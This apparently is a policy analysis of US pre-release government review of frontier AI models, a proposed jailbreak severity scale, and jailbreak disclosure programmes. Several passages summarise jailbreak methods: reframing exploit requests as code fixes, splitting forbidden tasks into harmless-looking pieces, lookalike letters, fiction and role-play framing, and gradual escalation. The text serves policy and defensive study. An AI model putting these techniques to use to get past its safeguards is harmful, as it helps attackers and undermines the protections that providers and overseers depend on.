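The order gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests that measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at helping to design a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition.

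CAISI does not appear in the order. Commerce has a consulting role through the director of NIST, and BGR notes that the May draft did not give the Commerce secretary even that role. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

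A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

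In the text published by the Federal Register, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer could comply fully and still wait well over a month to sell it generally.

Government access is subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Developers need these protections because an unreleased model is among the most valuable things they own, and a leak would help competitors and hackers. They have less protection against the government's decisions. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that developers can do little to challenge a designation because the record is classified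 and there is no defined standard.

The order disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement, but that clause only withholds a new power. Agencies keep every power they already have by law, and Commerce used one of those against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government merely for violating that clause.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

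The government began to influence releases before finishing the framework the order called for. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed press leaks that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not believe such a process should become the default. The press reported on July 8 that the government had cleared the models for general release, 12 days after the limited preview began.

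Lutnick let trusted partners return to Mythos 5 on the same day, so the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI were then available only to government-approved customers. Only Anthropic was under a legal order. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and they may not have needed to, because OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market within hours.

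The GPT-5.6 preview looks like the trusted-partner stage in the executive order, but the agencies had until August 1 to design that stage and set the threshold for a covered model. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows whether the NSA had a threshold in June, or whether GPT-5.6 passed it. The government did not publish a reason for its request or say what had changed by July 8. Officials may have spent the 12 days testing the models, trusted partners may have spent them repairing software, or officials may simply have become less worried.

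### The framework that the White House kept secret

On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finished the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). White House staff went through it with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to Fortune (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the document, so uninvited companies could not find out what it required (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

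Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who were briefed at those meetings and spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The table compares their account with the order.

| Subject | Executive order | Framework, as people briefed on it told Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of them clearly defined |
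| Open models | No mention | Excluded, with a statement that nothing restricts them after release |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides on the threshold; several agencies design the process | Officials from various parts of the administration, with no single office in charge |
| Version to test | Covered models, for up to 30 days | Preferably one as close to public release as possible |
| Protection of the model | Confidentiality, security and insider-risk terms | High-security storage, limits on staff access and detailed access logs |
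| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |

The framework's definition of a covered model seems looser than the order's. The order relies on a threshold score on a hacking test, whereas the framework refers to "national security risks", which officials could find in almost any advanced model. The people who spoke to Axios may have been summarising, and officials may still apply the classified threshold in each case. If they do not, coverage depends less on the NSA's tests than the order suggests, and more on officials' judgement.

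In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its launch, at about the same time as the US government. If the 30 days of US access are exclusive, British testers would have to wait for the US government to finish, and perhaps to accept them as a trusted partner.

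Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House science office soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly all of them. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the pages revealed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right also called for publication.

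On October 30 the government refused to hand over anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The refusal came with an index of the withheld documents, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. There were 30 records, 60 pages in all:

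- The framework itself is seven pages long and carries the date July 31.
- A draft executive order from May 24 is the only record that the government cited on the legal authority for the framework.
- The other 28 records are emails and one Commerce letter, dated from June 25 to September 17, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release.

The earliest of those 28 records is from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began, five weeks before the framework was complete, so officials were approving individual customers while they were still writing the rules. They were still approving customers in mid-September. The government justified withholding the records by saying that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director. This suggests that a developer submits a list of the customers it wants to serve and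 the government tells it which ones it may serve.

The government has a good reason to conceal the partners' names. A hacker who knew which companies had an unreleased model would know where to try to steal access to it. Concealing the framework is harder to justify. The government claimed, among others, an exemption for properly classified information, and its letter warned of "grave damage to national security". But in August the White House had described the framework as unclassified. Officials might have classified all or part of it since then. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

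### What testers can learn in 30 days

Testers can measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards stop people from using those abilities. A month is more adequate for measuring abilities than safeguards.

Officials test the model's abilities by giving it a fixed set of tasks and counting how many it completes. They can run many tasks at once, so they can do a lot of testing in a month. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because it might succeed with better tools, more computing power or another attempt. Claude Mythos Preview finished the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a tester who ran the simulation once would have a 70% chance of missing the ability, and one who ran it three times would still have a 34% chance.

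Testing safeguards is an open-ended search for ways past them, and finding none is hard to interpret. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours attacking a model and find no universal jailbreak. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, they can be about 95% confident that such testing finds fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average. But Anthropic has hundreds of millions of users. If one in 100,000 of 300 million users spent an hour a day attacking the model, they would add another 3,000 hours every day. Most of them would be less skilled than professional testers, but their combined hours would soon make up for that. The Amazon researchers' method was far from a universal jailbreak, but the people who tested Fable 5 before its launch had either missed it or not considered it serious.

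Officials need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. If they test only the protected version, they may miss a dangerous ability that the model hides by refusing requests and that a later jailbreak will expose. Testing without safeguards shows how dangerous the model could be, but not whether the public could use it that way. NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions models with safeguards reduced or removed, so CAISI's testing appears to cover both versions.

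The executive order is less complete because it calls for a benchmark of hacking ability and for access to models but does not mention safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would get the same score with their safeguards off. Officials can therefore use the NSA's threshold to identify which models deserve a close look, but not to determine whether a particular release is safe. Anthropic separately promised on June 30 to let officials test its safeguards, which helps fill the gap, though only for Anthropic.

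Providers also keep changing their models after release. Anthropic added a new safety classifier to Fable 5 three weeks after launch, so any earlier test results no longer described the product. A provider might instead relax a classifier after customers complain, or give a model new tools that make it better at hacking. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with this by providing for access after release as well as before. The order was supposed to build on those agreements, but it provides for access only before release.

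Officials ask for a version close to release. Tests on an early version can mislead because it may differ greatly from what customers will get. But if testers find a serious flaw in a nearly finished model, the developer has little time to correct it without postponing the launch. The order lets developers consult the government while a model is still under development. Two rounds of testing, an early one for abilities and a late one for safeguards, would address both problems better than a single window.

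This testing can inform the public only if someone publishes the results. After the June instruction to stop publishing, CAISI was to continue testing models for internal use only. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about their independence. Testers who answer to political officials may find it harder to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous or that an unpopular company's model is safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The public currently lacks such evidence for the government's reviews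 too.

### Early warning or licensing

Supporters of the order value the warning it could give. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the government benchmark as a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. It considers the benchmark a firmer basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and favors using it to support a mandatory system. GPT-5.6 offers no evidence either way, because the government published no findings about the models and no repairs that the preview made possible. The Fable 5 case is discouraging, because the warning that led the White House to act came from Amazon, not from Commerce's own tests. Better tests might catch more, but there is still no public example of advance access alerting US officials to a danger they would otherwise have missed.

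Critics argue that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Conner makes this argument in Lawfare and in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that preapproval would be involuntary. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, similarly writes that the government used the voluntary system to shape both releases.

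GPT-5.6 is a better example than Fable 5 of the review working roughly like licensing. The Commerce Department removed Fable 5 under export-control law, which would have been available even if Trump had never signed the June 2 order. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI wanted to sell its models widely and disliked the restriction, but it waited for the government's agreement, as a licence applicant would. In some ways OpenAI was worse off than an applicant, who would normally have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

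It is not known what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Protect Democracy writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, but this goes further than the evidence. The withheld emails show that officials decide which customers receive a covered model early, but not that officials have used the framework to block a general release. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of the preview stage, and it is reasonable to fear that it will also describe what comes after.

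The government would need a statute to make its approval compulsory. The order cites none that grants this power, and Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit system without one. The government's records do not weaken this argument, since the only document it cited on legal authority is a draft executive order. Even a statute might not be enough. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies restrictions on releasing open models or offering access to hosted ones as an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. American courts are very reluctant to allow such restraints under the First Amendment.

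The legal argument is convincing, but it did not help OpenAI, which had agreed to a government request. It is difficult to sue over something one has consented to. The government's weak legal position may even encourage it to make requests, since companies could ask a court to strike down a formal requirement.

Officials who can hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that demands about safety could turn into demands about what a model may say. No such demand on OpenAI has come to light. But the framework's secrecy means that one could exist without the public knowing, and the administration had already punished Anthropic over the military use of its models.

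Others object that government review will slow American companies. Stratfor warned in June that limits on release and export threatened US innovation and could help Chinese competitors sell their models. The delay to GPT-5.6 was too short to do much harm of this kind. At the AI Security Institute's rate, the best models improve by about 6% in 12 days, and OpenAI could serve some customers in the meantime. A longer delay would be more serious, particularly because foreign customers who cannot become trusted partners might choose a Chinese model instead.

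Uncertainty may harm developers more than delays do. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's case-by-case interventions in June as a "shadow AI policy" without clear rules. The framework has since given the invited companies some rules, but the order still sets no time limit on the trusted-partner stage. A developer planning a launch cannot tell its customers whether that stage will last 12 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, or several months.

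## A shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is

A developer that gets a model through government review still needs to know what could make officials take it off the market. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no common way to judge how serious the Amazon researchers' jailbreak was. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to deal with first, and governments had none for when to act. It was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in early July it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

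People did not even agree on what counted as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the hacker, "Pliny the Liberator", said his tricks included lookalike letters and fictional stories.

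### Why a rule of "no jailbreaks" would stop every release

The simplest rule would be to ban any model with a known jailbreak from the market. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks in its models, and OpenAI has made similar statements, so this rule would eventually take every frontier model off the market. Officials seem to have come close to it in the June talks, when they reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

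Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, argues mathematically in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that perfect guardrails are impossible. The argument draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. The final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST announced it on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.

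Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation and that its guardrails are a finite set of rules. At first he also assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. He treats the guardrails as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if there is a proof it can verify. The argument has four steps:

1. The number of prompts that a policy forbids is infinite. Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless request about the weather in front of it and telling the model to ignore that request.
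2. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer can print this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. This program can be short, because n is the only part of it that grows. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, which is only 20 bits when n is a million.
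4. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would have printed a prompt that no short program can print. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, even for the prompts of which it is true.

These steps are sound, and they follow a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy does not follow from them. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that length. The proof also never uses the fact that a useful model has to answer harmless questions. If it worked, it would also apply to a model that refuses every prompt, which nobody can jailbreak.

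Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a provider could in principle list all the bad ones and block them. Vassilev points out that in practice there are far too many for anyone to check.

His conclusion is very probably right anyway, because language is ambiguous. A historian, a student and a thief might all use the same words to ask how people break the encryption that banks use. A guardrail strict enough to stop the thief every time would block the historian and the student too. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem or role-play, or approach it gradually over a long conversation.

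In NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition* (2026), Vassilev recommends constant searches for new jailbreaks by red teams (testers who play the attacker), regular updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak cost more than attackers can afford. A provider following this advice will accumulate a long list of jailbreaks and will need a way to decide which are urgent.

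### The four axes and the rules for combining them

Anthropic proposed five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0: no further than scanners, public exploit kits or other available models | 4: expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
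| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to get from the recipe to a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the recipe? | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

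The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using AI models. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if it helps people who are already expert hackers, and lower if it produces many wrong answers that only an expert could sort out. A jailbreak that produces superb exploits, but only for someone who has spent years learning to manipulate chatbots, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

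The grader then works out the level as follows:

1. Score capability gain first. If it is zero, stop: the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it may be.
2. Otherwise score the other three axes and add up all four scores. The total determines a provisional level.
3. Consider whether the total understates the real danger. The grader may raise the level but may not lower it, so the provisional level is a floor.

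Anthropic gives three grounds for raising a jailbreak's level and allows for others. The first is a single result so dangerous that it requires a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The second is that the provider cannot fix the jailbreak soon because it exploits one of the model's basic abilities. The third is that the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others that have not yet been fixed.

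Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that gets a model to produce a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic also used the software vulnerability Log4Shell to show how the date affects the score. The flaw was in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs, and it let attackers run almost any code on an affected machine. It received the maximum CVSS score of 10, and about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*.

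Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The attacker would have gained a great deal, and Anthropic treats such a jailbreak as serious. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the attacker gains nothing because every scanner already detects it, so the scoring stops at CJS-0.

The 2021 case also helps explain why a grader may raise the level. If the jailbreak could find only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth. If a trusted researcher had discovered the jailbreak and kept it secret, it would also score 0 for discoverability. Half of the axes would then add nothing to the total, even though the jailbreak had exposed one of the worst software flaws on record. Anthropic's first ground for raising a level fits such a case well.

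### Scoring the Amazon finding

Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. The public facts about the Amazon finding are detailed enough for a rough score on the draft scale. The following is an unofficial estimate:

- **Capability gain: 0, if Anthropic's tests were right.** Weaker models matched the results in the report, so the scoring would end there, at CJS-0.
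- **Breadth: above 0.** The technique worked on several vulnerabilities.
- **Ease of weaponization: low to middling.** The request to "fix this code" was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts.
- **Discoverability: probably high.** The researchers found the technique within about two days of the model's release, and programmers ask models to fix code all the time. A grader might lower the score for the period when only Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew about it.

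The last three scores matter only if a grader rejects the zero on the first axis. A grader could reasonably reject it because the same technique might have led Fable 5 to harder flaws that no other public model could find.

Testers could have settled this by collecting vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 and other public models fail to find, then trying the Amazon technique on Fable 5 to see whether it found them. The score would have stayed at zero if Fable 5 had found none, and might have been as high as 4 if it had found many. A shared scale would have given the two sides a question they could answer by experiment, though it would not have made them agree in June.

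### What adding the scores implies

When a grader adds scores, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A technique that produces expert-level exploits against one kind of target, takes great skill to use and is secret might score 4, 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 5. A public trick that gives novices a little help with many simple attacks might score 1, 3, 4 and 4, for a total of 12, and so get the higher rating.

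That may be correct, since thousands of people could use the trick and perhaps only one could use the secret technique. But that one person might work for a foreign intelligence service and attack a power grid. The draft handles this by letting the grader raise the level, so some of the most dangerous cases depend on judgement rather than the formula.

Adding the scores is more defensible if each point multiplies the quantity an axis measures by a fixed factor. The expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly the harm from one attack multiplied by the number of attacks. If each point meant three times as much, scores of 2 and 3 would represent factors of 3² and 3³, whose product is 3⁵, so adding the points would be the same as multiplying the factors. Multiplying would also explain why zero capability gain ends the scoring, because any number of attacks multiplied by zero additional harm is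 zero.

Anthropic calls the levels "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests that it had something like this in mind. With a factor of three per point, the public trick would be 3⁷, or 2,187, times as serious as the secret technique, but rough judgements on four axes cannot support such a precise comparison. The levels are more useful for ranking jailbreaks than for measuring how much worse one is than another.

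Discoverability poses a different problem because it changes when someone publishes the jailbreak. A jailbreak that a researcher reports privately scores 0 on this axis at first, then jumps to the maximum if the recipe appears online. A provider that relies on the first score may put off a repair that publication would suddenly make urgent. The first score may also be too low, since an attacker could have found the same technique without telling anyone.

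### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, and those tools are improving quickly. The Frontier Model Forum warned in February that an advanced hacking ability may later become ordinary defensive practice. A jailbreak that is alarming in June could look unremarkable by the end of the year if tools keep improving at the pace Britain's AI Security Institute estimated. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and someone has to recheck it as new models appear.

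Anthropic's own rules changed within three months. In June the Amazon researchers needed a workaround to make Fable 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its successor, Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, does this for any user, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It still blocks the search in compiled programs, where attackers without the source code are more likely to be looking. Anthropic also now permits the model to write inputs that demonstrate a known flaw, and Fable 5.1 did so in some outside tests. Much of what the researchers obtained in June would probably not count as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

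This is a sensible measure of what one jailbreak adds. If an attacker can get the same help from a free Chinese model, blocking it in Fable 5 protects nobody and inconveniences defenders. But the score can fall to zero while the total danger rises. If ten companies release models that can write the same kind of exploit, each company can correctly rate a jailbreak that unlocks this ability as CJS-0, even though attackers will have ten sources of help instead of one.

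Because the baseline is what is already available, a company that releases a capable model with weak safeguards also makes jailbreaks of its competitors' models look less serious. Regulators could separately record how much a jailbreak adds to that baseline and how dangerous the unlocked ability is in itself. Providers could use the first measure to decide what to repair today, and officials could use the second to see whether the whole market had become more dangerous.

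### Two decades of scoring software flaws

Anthropic took the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as its precedent. CVSS scores the severity of a software flaw using factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much a successful attack would damage the secrecy and integrity of data. It gave software makers and their customers a shared way to describe how serious a flaw is, but problems arose when organisations used the score to decide which flaws to repair first.

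CVSS scores measure how bad an attack would be in theory. They do not show whether anyone is attacking, whether the vulnerable machine is connected to the internet, or whether the business depends on it. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Security specialists responded by adding two other systems:

- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features, including data from companies that monitor attacks. Organisations using it can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work, but the estimate leaves out how important the affected machine is to its owner.
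- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. Instead of producing a number, it leads an organisation through questions about exploitation, exposure and consequences to a decision about how urgently to act. It needs data about each flaw that is often incomplete.

The US government has changed its own rules accordingly. Under directive BOD 26-04, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now bases federal agencies' repair requirements on SSVC instead of CVSS. A government that tied a legal duty to a CJS level alone would risk repeating the mistake CISA has just corrected.

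The CJS scale avoids part of the problem because two of its axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, cover the likelihood of attack, which critics complained CVSS lacked. But graders estimate both by judgement, whereas EPSS derives its estimates from records of real attacks. An equivalent for jailbreaks would require providers to pool their records of attempted misuse.

None of the four axes covers whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, even though Anthropic's June 30 example of the worst kind of case included active use. The July draft's three grounds for raising a level don't include active use either, although a grader could add it. It would be simpler to list it as a fourth ground.

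Resilient Cyber also wants the score to reflect what the jailbroken model can access. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous against an AI agent that runs a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. This is a fair criticism if companies use the scale to protect their own systems. But Anthropic designed the scale for attackers who use a jailbroken model against somebody else, and in that case the model's access to its owner's systems matters less.

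### Competing scales and disputed scores

When Anthropic proposed its draft scale, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of the most serious software security risks, was already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), then at version 0.8. AIVSS gives a numerical score to many kinds of flaw in AI systems, including poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals, though its initial focus is AI agents. Its developers have already combined it with SSVC's decision trees. AIVSS is useful to a company assessing the AI systems it runs, but the CJS scale is better suited to a provider and a government discussing one jailbreak.

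0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them on its own scale from 0 to 10. *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the results are. A technique that works on every company's model gets a higher score from 0DIN because it affects more vendors, but it might get a lower one on the CJS scale if a grader decides that an attacker could get the same help from any of the other models. Anthropic's draft does not make clear whether the baseline includes other models only in their intended use or also after a jailbreak.

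The choice of grader matters most for capability gain, because a zero there overrides everything else. A provider has a strong interest in giving that zero, and it usually has the best information about its own model. The rule that nobody may lower the total does not prevent this, since a provider can give low scores from the start. Anthropic's draft does not specify who settles disputes or who may raise a level.

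A software maker can score its own flaws, and NIST's analysts may check those scores by publishing their own beside them. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc* (2025), the analysts agreed with the company on 183 of 232 ratings, or 78.9%. In one disagreement, Trend Micro had judged that an attacker would need a low level of access to the system, and NIST found that none was necessary. Trend Micro specialises in security and was using an established scale with precise definitions. Graders using a new scale with vaguer terms such as "significantly accelerates" will probably disagree more often.

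Resilient Cyber proposes moving the scale to an independent organisation, preferably OWASP, because companies will have trouble persuading others to trust a scale they own and use to rate their own products. Its author has a stake in this as a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS, but the argument is sound. The founders also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies, so OWASP would start with some company involvement. CAISI could be the outside grader for the most serious cases, since it already tests models with reduced safeguards and could repeat a provider's comparison with other models. Some providers would be wary of its judgement, however, because it is close to the White House.

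### The scale in use

Anthropic was using the four axes by September. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it described a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to discover, easy to weaponize and universal, on a model that gives attackers a large gain. It reported no evidence of such a jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic referred readers to the July draft for the framework, so it had apparently not replaced the draft by then. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the drafting, but that does not commit them to grading jailbreaks of their own models on the scale.

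The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's statement rules out little, because a jailbreak could be universal, easy to use and very dangerous, and still not be critical if it was hard to discover. The reviewer infers only that Anthropic could have made the same statement if it knew of such a jailbreak, not that it knows of one.

Anthropic's tests did find less serious failures. In one test, an automated attacker could send Fable 5.1 up to 400 requests, see which ones the safeguards blocked, and go back to try another approach. Its goals included building ransomware and stealing data. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the attacker succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.6% against Fable 5.

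Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on the model and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that each looked harmless, and in four of them eventually got a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well on their own, which would make the capability gain zero, but it does not describe a test of this. Anthropic's account of these results gives no CJS level for any of the ten, or for the automated attacker's successes, so officials reading it can tell that none was critical, but not whether any was a CJS-3.

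## How researchers and companies report jailbreaks

Outside researchers who find a jailbreak often have trouble reporting it, and nobody can grade it until they do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that many companies have no official route for jailbreak reports, that most existing routes require researchers to keep their findings secret indefinitely, and that each company grades reports by criteria it does not publish. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programme pages support most of the criticism, though Anthropic offers more ways to report than Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge.

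### The routes open in 2026

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for universal jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, an accepted researcher gets a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a model with the company's current classifiers. The researcher looks for one technique that draws detailed answers to a wide range of the questions. Anthropic bases the payment on how detailed and accurate the answers are, which it scores with an internal rubric.

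In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants similarly had to find a single prompt that makes the model answer all five of the company's questions in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. On July 9 OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward.

Anthropic has a separate programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive flaw reports. It announced the programme on June 30, the day the government lifted the export controls. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers don't have to sign anything and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. They suspect that Anthropic was more open about hacking than about biology because of government pressure, not the size of the risk. The timing supports them, but secrecy is also easier to justify in biology,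 because nobody can recall instructions for making a pathogen, while a software maker can patch a flaw that a jailbreak exposes.

Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude jailbreaks from their larger public bounty programmes. A May 2026 policy limits Anthropic's general bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent. It excluded jailbreaks and referred interested researchers to occasional private campaigns. OpenAI may still reward a flaw case by case if it leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

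Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a researcher who can't or won't join a bounty has nowhere safe to send a biology jailbreak. This overstates the problem in Anthropic's case. Its May policy gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks, and in January 2026 its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered anyone a form for reporting universal biology jailbreaks.

However, these routes come with few assurances. In its May policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, but it is unclear whether either promise applies to jailbreaks, which are outside the programme. The uncertainty matters because anyone who tries to get harmful answers out of a model is breaking the provider's usage rules.

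| Route | Open to | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Indefinite, even after repair, unless Anthropic consents |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement, which for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No agreement; researchers coordinate the date of publication with Anthropic |
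| Anthropic's email address and biology form | Anyone | None offered | No terms stated |

OpenAI's top reward for ordinary software flaws is much higher, at $172,000 with bonuses, but it is for exceptional finds, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The usual base payment for a critical flaw in ChatGPT is at most $30,000, less than OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. The lack of a reward for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking is a bigger gap, since a skilled person may need weeks to find one.

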